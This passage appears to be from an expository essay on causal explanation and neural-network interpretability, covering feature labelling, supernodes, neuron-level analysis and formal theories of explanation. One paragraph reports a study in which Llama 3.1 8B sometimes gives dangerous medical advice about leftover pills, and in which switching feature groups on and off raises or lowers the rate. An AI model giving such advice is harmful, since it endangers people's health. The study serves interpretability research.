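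Their cholesterol example shows that people may not know how to act on a variable even when its name is familiar. Suppose that "bad" cholesterol (LDL) and "good" cholesterol (HDL) vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that a heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. A researcher measures only total cholesterol, LDL + HDL. In data collected without intervening, the score rises by an average of 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol. But an action can raise total cholesterol by one unit through LDL, which raises the score by 2, or through HDL, which lowers it by 1. The numbers are invented, but the advice "lower your total cholesterol" would be equally ambiguous with realistic ones.

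Identifiability does not tell a person what a latent variable means. An identifiability theorem makes assumptions about the experiments in the data, such as that each one changed a single latent variable. Someone who uses the model later may change several at once, and the model can then predict the wrong result even though its variables are correct. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under one testable interpretation, the predictions remain valid if every possible action changes only one latent variable. That assumption covers everything anyone might do, not only the experiments already carried out.

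In established sciences, protocols and shared background knowledge usually settle what counts as intervening on a variable. Most people also know roughly how to raise their savings, although borrowing the money would raise their debts too. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a latent variable that a computer has just extracted from payment records. A person who learns that raising the second variable by 1 would reverse a refusal won't know what to do, even if they are able to do it, because the variable has no name and there is no convention for what counts as raising it.

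### Latent variables in a cell

Biologists face both problems when they model cells. The standard causal model of a cell uses the measured activity of genes as its variables. *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* describes several ways in which latent variables improve it:

- They can stand for things that the experiment didn't measure. Many drugs act on proteins, for example, but single-cell data usually don't include protein concentrations.
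- They can be less noisy, because a method typically infers each one from several measurements.
- They can remove loops. If two genes suppress each other, the cell settles into a state in which one is active and the other isn't. A standard SCM can't contain arrows in both directions, but it can have one latent variable for the state of the pair, with an arrow to each gene.

A biologist could easily name the variable in the last example, because they would know which two genes it was meant to describe. But when a computer learns variables from the whole data set, the paper reports that it is usually unclear which biological quantities they correspond to. Attempts to match them to known groups of genes that work together had produced no significant results when the paper appeared in 2023.

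Variables that people can't interpret also make the causal model harder to improve. Biologists have databases of known connections between genes that could help fill in the graph, but they can use them only if the graph's variables correspond to entities in the databases. In this case, interpretability helps people find the right arrows as well as explain them, so it is difficult to leave until the causal work is over.

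Researchers often model a gene-editing experiment as an intervention that sets a single gene's activity to zero, but the edit may fail, may only partly remove other genes' influence on the target, or may affect genes that nobody meant to change. If the edit affects several latent variables, an analyst who assumes it changed only one may recover the wrong variables.

### Starting from human concepts

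Another approach is to look only for the concepts people care about, instead of recovering every latent variable and then trying to name them. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, represent a simple concept as a direction a in the latent space. The value of the concept for a given observation is

⟨a, z⟩ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

All observations with the same value b lie on a flat surface in that space. If the concept is redness, each surface contains the images with one intensity of red.

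The method uses one general data set and several that somebody has filtered by concept. Filtering is imprecise, so an image with latent variables z appears in a filtered set with a probability density proportional to

q(b − ⟨a, z⟩) p(z)

where p is the distribution in the general data set and q is a bell curve. Images close to the desired value b are more likely to get through the filter.

Suppose we want to learn redness and size. We could collect a general set of images, a set of bright red objects, a set of large objects, and a set of small, dark red objects. These four sets meet the theorem's conditions on variety because redness and size each appear at two different values, and each has a set filtered for it but not for the other. The theorem then guarantees that we can recover both concepts, up to their order, their scale and a constant shift.

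Identifying n concepts typically requires about n + 2 data sets. If there are 1,000 latent variables but we want only five concepts, seven data sets could be enough, whereas Rajendran and colleagues say that standard causal representation learning would need about 1,000. Fewer are needed because the rest of the latent space is left unidentified.

In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the average correlation between recovered and true concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues also used their ideas to make the language model LLaMA more truthful. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier method they tried, though their method also changed the model's behaviour more. The LLaMA experiment is weak evidence that the approach provides explanations. It did not test the recovery theorem, because it assumed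 that the model already represented truth as a direction, and nobody checked whether the result helped a person understand anything.

The theory also makes the substantial assumptions that concepts correspond to directions in some latent space, are linearly independent, and vary separately enough in the data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees relied on specific assumptions such as linearity. It offers guarantees for a more general setting, based on the idea that people learn concepts by comparing things.

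This answers the naming problem well when people already know which concepts they want. Whoever collects a set of dark red objects must be able to recognise dark red, so the meaning comes from the person who filters the data. As with causal models whose nodes experts chose in advance, someone does the interpreting before the causal modelling starts.

A method that starts from existing concepts will not find anything outside them. If the most important cause in a cell is a process that biologists have not yet described, nobody can collect examples of it by name. It may then be better to recover the variable first and learn what it means later. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that this can work in chess, where concepts drawn from a machine helped grandmasters improve.

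## Naming the nodes inside a neural network

Researchers who study a neural network have its complete causal graph but no names for the nodes, so they usually have to recover the variables first, by extracting features, and then try to label them with what they mean. This is the most developed example of an interpretability stage, and AI systems now do much of the work.

### Extracting features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activity of one layer as a combination of features, with only a few active at once. In a simple version, if x is the layer's activity, the autoencoder calculates

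f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, which has a length of 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the layer's activity. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ makes this penalty heavier.

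Suppose a layer has only two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activity is (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder can copy it exactly by using 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or by using 2 of the third. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the third feature.

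That choice may be wrong, because the network might have been combining two separate things. Joshi and colleagues point out that the training finds one sparse way to reconstruct the activity but doesn't rule out other sets of features that would do as well. It therefore doesn't establish that the features are the network's own concepts, as researchers often hope.

Attribution graphs often use a similar model called a transcoder, which reproduces a layer's output from its input. The features it learns also have no names.

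### Writing and scoring a label

To label a feature, researchers search a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly. They mark the words on which it is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give the model five passages, along with the words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. The next-word evidence helps distinguish a feature that represents Texas from one that promotes "Texas" as the next word, which they would label "say Texas".

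OpenAI researchers introduced a common way of scoring labels in 2023. A second language model, the simulator, is given only the label and some text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Suppose a feature's strength on the four words "Dallas is in Texas" is 4, 0, 0 and 8. A simulator given the label "Texas" might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.87. Given "Texas and its cities", it might predict 5, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is exactly 1 because the predictions are proportional to the real strengths, even though they are too high.

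Patel and colleagues use multiple-choice tests instead. When a language model was given a label and ten passages, five of which activated the feature, 85.4% of its choices were right, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was given the evidence about a feature and ten possible labels, it chose the right label 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Grouping features into supernodes

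Even with good labels, a graph of several hundred features takes a long time to read, so researchers group features that seem to play the same role into supernodes. Patel and colleagues report that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

A standard test case is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a language model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A readable graph of this process should have a supernode for Texas, although the prompt doesn't name the state.

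Two other recent methods also automate the grouping. They are Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, first released in 2025, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*. The three methods rely on different evidence about what a feature does:

| Method | Evidence about each feature | Grouping | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Its activity on the original prompt and four or five related ones | Fixed rules assign a role and a name, and features that share both are merged | A word from the prompts |
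| Arora and colleagues | The words that activate it and the next words it promotes, over many prompts | A clustering algorithm, with the number of groups chosen by a researcher | Language models propose, score and summarise descriptions |
| Patel and colleagues | A written label | A language model sorts the labels | The same language model |

Birardi and Paulo use related prompts because a feature's activity on a single prompt can be ambiguous. For example, one feature is most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could mean that it detects that word. On the related prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital". It therefore seems to promote "capital" as the next word, and the method names it "Say (capital)".

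The rules distinguish four roles. A feature may detect one particular word, respond to a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship such as "containing", or promote a word that is about to appear. For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". Anyone who doubts an assignment can look up the rule that produced it. But the four roles are a simplification, since three statistical methods for grouping the features by behaviour suggested between eight and thirteen groups.

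Arora and colleagues work with the network's own neurons. For each pair of neurons, they measure how similar the words that activate them are (a) and how similar their effects on the next word are (b). They replace any negative value with zero and combine the two as

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but promote mostly different words, their input similarity a might be 0.9 and their output similarity b might be 0.1. Their combined similarity is then 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. Neurons with opposite effects on the output have a combined similarity of zero. In tests on prompts about capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for three standard clustering methods.

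Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, read the labels of the 50 most influential features and propose groups. The model assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, then merges or drops groups that don't help explain the answer. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

Their method ignores the arrows in the graph and where each feature is active in the network and the prompt. Causal analysis selects the features, but the grouping depends on what the labels mean and on a language model's judgment of which distinctions a reader needs. Here, the interpretability stage clearly adds information that the causal graph doesn't contain.

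### Do the supernodes do what their names suggest?

If a supernode really represents Texas, changing it should change the model's answer in a predictable way. Patel and colleagues tested 100 prompts about the capital of the state or country containing a given place. Their method found a supernode for the state or country in 97 of them. The correct answer generally became less likely when they suppressed that supernode and more likely when they amplified it.

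Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect answers. To turn Indianapolis into Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. They repeated the test on other two-step questions and compared the supernodes with random features and with the most influential features in the graph:

| Question | Redirected with supernodes | With random features | With the most influential features |
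|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a certain character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case results, because a change counted as successful if it worked with any of seven combinations of supernodes at any of a range of strengths. The random features got only three tries per question, with the same search over strengths. The test shows that the supernodes can control the answer, but a person who picked one combination and one strength in advance would succeed less often.

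Because someone had annotated the Dallas graph by hand, Birardi and Paulo used it to try to change the answers for the other 49 states to Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the human ones. When they shuffled the names on the human supernodes but kept the same features, it worked for none. The names had to be roughly right because the experiment used them to decide which features to amplify for the city, the state and the capital.

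Some names were only roughly right. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the features in the Kansas supernodes, the model sometimes answered "Hutchinson", another city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The features seemed to represent Kansas cities in general.

A name can also suggest the wrong effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt about leftover pills that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The unmodified model gave harmful responses 28% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its name suggests. But switching off another group, "medication safety deflection", lowered it to zero. A third group was labelled "urgent medication reminders", but the researchers concluded from its effects that it probably helped the model follow instructions in general.

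An engineer who wanted to make the model safer might therefore strengthen "medication safety deflection", but doubling its activity produced harmful advice in 38% of responses. The label could still be a fair description of the texts that activate the group, even though it doesn't predict how the group affects the answer.

### Comparing AI and human annotators

Patel and colleagues compared their method with human annotations of 15 graphs. The prompts included simple sums, grammar questions and analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:". In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In another, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

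| Supernodes | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic supernodes did about as well or better on both tests. The ranking was roughly the same when two other language models were used as judges. No people took part in the scoring, so the results don't show whether people would find the automatic graphs easier to understand.

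The first test also favours the automatic method. A language model formed those supernodes by comparing written labels, and a language model also matches written labels in the test. The human annotators may have grouped features for reasons that the labels don't capture, such as where the features sit in the graph. A language model also wrote the descriptions for both sides, so the annotators' own names were never tested. The difference was small in the test that used texts, which is fairer.

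Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions of eight groups of neurons with descriptions that language models wrote from the same evidence. They scored both sets with a simulator. For descriptions of what activates a group, the average correlation was 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the models. For descriptions of what a group promotes, it was 0.648 for the expert and 0.812 for the models.

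However, the models' score for each group was the best of 20 attempts. The models also did worse than the expert on some groups, such as the inputs of "say Austin", where they scored 0.437 and the expert scored 0.665. The expert may have been writing for a human reader, whereas the models' descriptions were chosen for how useful they were to a simulator. The comparison supports using AI for a first draft of the labels, but it doesn't establish which descriptions people would understand better.

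Labels can score well without explaining how a model works. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 sums to see whether the supernodes would show the model calculating the last digit and the approximate size separately, as earlier researchers had found. Each supernode name may have been accurate, but a language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 described any step in the arithmetic. Most named digits or symbols in the prompt, as in "plus sign", and others were as vague as "numeric context", so together they didn't explain how the model adds.

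### AI systems as readers of large graphs

Automatic labelling also lets researchers examine far more graphs than they could read themselves. Patel and colleagues produced labelled graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. A language model rated each graph on several criteria, such as whether it contained a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers used these ratings to select ten graphs to inspect, and found two of them interesting.

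One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes for rivers, although the prompt hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been preparing to mention a river before it wrote "Fork".

This is a sensible use of AI, because a person still checks the graphs that matter and a mistaken rating usually wastes only a few minutes. But the selection can also leave out interesting graphs. The researchers didn't report how many there were among the 990 they never read, and a language model that looks for known kinds of surprise might miss a new one.

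Arora and colleagues think AI will be essential even if researchers learn to reverse-engineer networks completely. They argue that the resulting formal description would still have to be turned into something people can understand. This is the main claim of those who expect a separate interpretability stage, and Arora and colleagues have built tools for both steps.

### What evidence does a label need?

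A label such as "Texas" is usually meant to say what a feature represents. Joshi and colleagues argue that the standard score supports only a weaker claim, that the label predicts when the feature is active on new text. They compare three kinds of claim with the evidence that researchers usually have:

| Method | What researchers want to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the network's unique set of concepts | The features are a sparse way to reconstruct its activity |
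| Automatic label | The feature represents the concept in the label | The label predicts when the feature is active |
| Circuit | This part of the network is a key cause of the behaviour | Removing it changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

Several labels can predict the same activity. Suppose the five passages that most strongly activate a feature are all about the Texas oil industry. The labels "Texas", "oil" and "Texas oil" would all fit. They would also do well on randomly chosen passages, because few of those mention Texas or oil. A better test would include an article about schools in Texas and another about oil in Norway.

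Interventions help, but they have a similar limit. We can switch off the feature and rerun the network on the same prompt to see what changes, but it is harder to tell whether the edit removed "Texas" and nothing else. The answer might change from Austin because the feature also represented cities, or because removing any strong feature disrupts the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods similarly appeared to detect a dead salmon's response to photographs of people. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

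Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labels can score highly even on random structure, so features from random networks are a useful comparison when judging labels. The high scores may be because a random network preserves some of the patterns already in the text. If a feature is active whenever the input contains "Texas", the label "Texas" may be accurate, but the label alone doesn't show that the network learned anything about Texas or uses the feature to answer questions.

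The redirection tests of Birardi and Paulo partly answer these objections. Their random features matched the supernodes in number and in their distribution across layers, so those properties can't explain the result. But the tests can't show that the chosen grouping is the only one that works. The human annotators' supernodes contained about 20 features and the automatic ones 458, yet both redirected answers for about four-fifths of the states.

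Uniqueness may matter less for a usable explanation than Joshi and colleagues suggest, since two different groupings could both help an engineer predict how a model will respond to questions about capitals. But an automatic score measures how well a language model predicts a feature's activity, and an engineer usually wants to predict the network's answers. A label could score perfectly and still be useless for predicting those answers.

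### Single neurons may be easier to read

Much of this work assumes that researchers have to replace a network's neurons with learned features. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

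In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activity. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3 32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

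Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to detect a mixture of things because their role expanded from one starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the auditor includes. Cammarata warns against treating them as precise. Still, they are far from the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier OpenAI project, started by Cammarata, found interpretable by its most generous measure.

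A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in that part of the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Another model used descriptions written by AI agents to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions could distinguish between similar topics.

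Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on when the neuron is active didn't mention "John".

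If a label describes only the passages that activate a neuron, it may list topics as different as software and scripture, making the neuron look like an arbitrary mixture. Describing the neuron's output instead can produce a shorter and more useful label.

If these results hold up, researchers could skip the sparse autoencoder. The nodes would be the network's own, so researchers would no longer have to ask whether a learned feature belongs to the network or to the tool that extracted it. Attribution graphs would also need no error terms for activity that the substitute features fail to reproduce. Arora and colleagues already build their graphs from neurons, and report that these graphs can be about as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

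The graphs would still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs per word to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per word. So even if individual neurons can be named, people may still need supernodes to summarise them.

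Shone and Dunlap also found that facts remain spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they or an AI agent selected neurons based on the neurons' descriptions and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using selected neurons to change the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. These results suggest that the descriptions contain useful information, at least for researchers and AI agents who know how to apply it.

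Even if every neuron in a network had a good name, the network might contain far more than anyone needs to know. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. Most of a network's nodes will be irrelevant to such an investigation.

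### Building models with named nodes

An alternative is to choose the names before training. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues do this in *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2025). Their models predict a set of human concepts from the input and connect them in a causal graph that leads to the final answer. The graph is part of the model, so nobody has to search for the concepts afterwards.

Imagine a model that looks at a photograph of a road and decides whether a driver should slow down. Its graph might be:

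rain → wet road → slippery road → slow down

Suppose the photograph shows a dry road after a short shower, but the model predicts that the road is wet. A person who notices the error can set "wet road" to false. The model then recalculates "slippery road" and "slow down", but doesn't change its prediction of rain. With an ordinary network, that person would first have to find out whether anything inside it represented a wet road.

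Dominici and colleagues report that their models can match the accuracy of networks without such a graph. When people correct a mistaken concept, both the model's final answers and its explanations of particular cases become more accurate. Users can also ask what the model would have predicted if a concept had been different. But the arrows describe how the model reaches its answers, so a correct answer about the model could still be wrong about roads.

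The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the concepts and label examples of them. Labeling 10,000 photographs for ten yes/no concepts takes 100,000 labels, compared with 10,000 for the final answer alone. An AI system could provide many of the labels, but people would have to check whether it used the words as they do. Even with accurate labels, the "wet road" node might also carry information about the time of day, a problem called concept leakage.

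The model's explanations are also limited to the concepts its designers thought of. If drivers in the training data slowed down because of glare, and glare isn't in the graph, the model must either omit its effect or encode it under another variable's name. The approach therefore suits fields in which experts already agree on the relevant concepts, such as fracture grading. It is less suitable for a general language model, whose users may ask about almost anything.

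## Selecting an answer that someone can act on

A lender that printed the loan graph on a refusal letter would leave most applicants' questions unanswered, even though the graph has only four nodes, all with familiar names. Someone still has to choose which causes to mention and, for applicants who want to do something about the refusal, which changes to suggest.

### Which causes to mention

In 1981 the philosopher Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that would contain all the causes of an event and the laws connecting them. Nobody could write one in full, but Railton thought a statement explains an event to the extent that it gives us information from this text. David Lewis similarly wrote in 1986 that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history".

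On this view, an explanation is an extract from something like a true SCM, but almost any extract would count. Telling our applicant "You were born 30 years ago" would give true information about the causal history of the refusal, because age affects income, but few applicants would be satisfied with it.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology on which parts of a causal chain people choose as an explanation. In one often-studied story, Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes. Psychologists asked people to imagine being a relative of Mr Jones and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People tended to change his route if he had taken an unusual one home, and the time if he had left work early. People who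 imagined being the truck driver's relatives more often changed something the driver did.

People also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. In another story, Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was late because he stopped at a bar and had three delays he couldn't control, such as heavy traffic. When asked what they would change, people overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the story.

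Miller concludes that showing someone a causal chain does not necessarily explain it, and that most people could not interpret the causal chain behind an AI model's decision however it was presented. The review also partly supports the causal view, because people find statistical relationships unsatisfying unless they also hear about an underlying cause. But these experiments show which causes people pick and don't test whether those causes are useful to them. For example, Mr Bianchi's relatives might learn more from the traffic than from the bar.

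### Compared with what?

According to many of the researchers in Miller's review, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. If we ask why the space shuttle Challenger exploded when most shuttles don't, "faulty seals" is a better answer than "oxygen in the atmosphere", because oxygen is present at every launch.

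The foil can change the answer even when the graph and the facts stay the same. Our applicant, with an income of 40, savings of 25 and a score of 90, might compare the refusal with any of these approvals:

| Approved applicant | Income | Savings | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 40 | 42 | 124 | Your colleague has more savings |
| A sister | 75 | 25 | 125 | Your sister earns more |
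| The same person, before buying a car | 40 | 41 | 122 | You have spent 16 of your savings |

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that contrastive answers are also easier for both people, because they can ignore whatever the fact and the foil share. In the table, each answer mentions only one variable.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are similar, but the first concerns the difference between two outcomes, while the second concerns input changes that would lead to a different outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that this distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a loan. Even then, an applicant can have several comparisons in mind, as the table shows.

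*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle contrast anyway. Other philosophers cited in Miller's review argue that someone who is merely curious may want the whole chain of causes. This is plausible, but the explainer then also has to find out whether the person wants a comparison at all. People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller warns that an AI system may have difficulty eliciting it.

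### What the hearer already knows

An answer can cite the right cause and still be useless because the person already knows it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, build this into a formal definition. They represent a person's knowledge as K, the set of situations that the person considers possible. If the person knows the causal model but not all the facts, then X = x explains an outcome relative to K when it meets four conditions:

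- **EX1:** The outcome occurs in every situation in K. In other words, the person already accepts that it happened.
- **EX2:** In every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome. Roughly, this means that changing X could prevent the outcome, perhaps once certain other variables have particular values.
- **EX3:** No smaller part of X = x meets EX2. This removes irrelevant details, such as the fact that an arsonist sneezed while dropping a match.
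- **EX4:** X = x is true in some situations in K and false in others, so the person considers it possible but doesn't already know it.

In Halpern and Pearl's main example, a forest burns down after two arsonists drop matches, and both matches are needed. Suppose the hearer also considers it possible that only one arsonist dropped a match but lightning burned the forest. "The first arsonist dropped a match" then fails EX2, because it is true in a situation where lightning was the cause. "Both arsonists dropped matches" meets all four conditions. If one match would have been enough, either arsonist's match would be an explanation by itself. If the hearer knows that it took both matches and that nothing else could have started the fire, the hearer can work out what happened, so there is nothing left to explain.

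The definition also depends on exactly what we want to explain. Suppose a forest catches fire in June after heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain can explain why the forest burned in June, but not why it burned at all.

One causal model can therefore give different explanations to different people. To someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, "he worked with asbestos" may explain why Mr Johansson is ill. Someone who already knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes lung cancer. Similarly, a loan officer who knows the lender's rule and our applicant's income needs to be told about the savings, while the applicant, who knows the savings, needs to be told the rule.

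Halpern and Pearl extend the definition to people who are unsure of the causal model, by pairing a fact with a statement about what causes what. But the extended version of EX4 still requires the fact to be new. Read literally, it leaves our applicant without an explanation, because they already know their savings and lack only the rule. This conflicts with the asbestos example, which seems right.

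The definition also allows explanations that are little more than names. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. The picture tube may be faulty, but pictures also sometimes disappear for unknown reasons. If the model treats those reasons as background factors, an explanation can't cite them, so there may be no explanation. If we give them a node instead, the node can become an explanation, even though we have learned nothing about the reasons. Halpern and Pearl compare this to invoking gods, or to naming a cluster of symptoms. We could do the same in the loan example by adding a node called "thrift" to represent the 5 at the end of the savings equation.

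An answer may also be good enough without meeting every condition. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and we hear that she went to the Canary Islands. This isn't a full explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call her trip a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. They also measure explanatory power, which is low for a cause like oxygen that barely changes the chance of a fire. More powerful explanations tend to be more detailed and so less likely to be true, and the definition doesn't determine how to balance power against probability.

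### Choosing variables automatically

Software can make some of these choices. Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, present competing explanations as a tree. Their method measures how much information about the outcome flows from each variable when somebody sets that variable. It puts the variable with the largest flow at the root, draws a branch for each of its values, and repeats the search along each branch. The score at the end of a branch is

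log₂ [P(outcome, if we set the variables on the branch) / P(outcome)]

A positive score means that setting those variables makes the outcome more likely.

One of their examples concerns a drug that lowers the recovery rate from 70% to 60% among men and from 30% to 20% among women. Suppose there are 40 men and 40 women, and that 30 of the men and 10 of the women take the drug. Then 36 of the 80 patients recover, or 45%, and the groups compare as follows:

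| Patients | Recovered | Share of all recoveries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the drug | 18 of 30 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Men without the drug | 7 of 10 | 19% | 0.64 |
| Women with the drug | 2 of 10 | 6% | −1.17 |
| Women without the drug | 9 of 30 | 25% | −0.58 |

To explain why a patient recovered, methods that look for the most probable combination return "a man who took the drug", because half of those who recovered fit that description. The causal tree gives the highest score to "a man who didn't take the drug", which is a better explanation because the drug makes recovery less likely. An older kind of tree that didn't account for causal direction could give wet grass as an explanation for rain.

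Nielsen and colleagues judged the trees by whether the explanations seemed intuitive, and did not test them with users. They also did some of the selecting themselves. In a medical network, for example, they excluded a node meaning "tuberculosis or lung cancer" because it existed only for modeling convenience.

Trees rank combinations by how much they raise the probability of an outcome. ICECREAM, a method that Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, introduce, looks instead for the smallest set of variables that is enough to guarantee it. For an outcome y and a set of variables C, the score is

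score(C) = 1 − log P(y, if we set C to its actual values) / log P(y)

A score of 1 means the set guarantees the outcome by itself. The method tries single variables, then pairs, then triples, and stops at the first size where a set scores high enough.

Suppose an online service fails only when two independent components fail together. One fails 10% of the time and the other 80%, so the service fails 8% of the time. When the service has failed, the component that rarely fails scores 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.08 = 0.91, the other scores 0.09, and only the pair scores 1. In simulations of a ten-service system, ICECREAM identified the causes of failures with nearly 100% accuracy even when three or more errors were responsible, while the accuracy of the other methods dropped sharply in those cases.

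Oesterle and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 German loan applications. For one applicant rated high-risk, ICECREAM found that age group, housing and job status were enough to determine the result. The prediction barely changed when the researchers randomised the other 18 features. A standard Shapley-value ranking placed the purpose of the loan, housing and personal status highest. On average, predictions were about as stable with the top-ranked features fixed as with ICECREAM's sets fixed, but a ranking doesn't show how many of its features are needed to determine the result.

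The method can't yet explain a continuous outcome, such as an interest rate, and trying every combination takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

Knowing what guarantees a refusal also doesn't tell an applicant how to get approved. Suppose nobody who applies to our lender earns more than 65. With savings fixed at 25, even the highest earner would score only 115 and be refused, so ICECREAM would report savings as the whole explanation. An applicant might conclude that a higher income wouldn't help, even though it usually leads to higher savings, and the two together could be enough for approval.

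### Four ways to reach 120

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which describe a situation with a better result, from algorithmic recourse, which also includes the actions that lead there. Our applicant could reach the required score of 120 in several ways:

| Change | Effect on the other variables | Score |
|---|---|---|
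| Raise income to 70 | None, if savings stay at 25 | 70 + 50 = 120 |
| Raise income to 55 | Savings rise to 32.5 | 55 + 65 = 120 |
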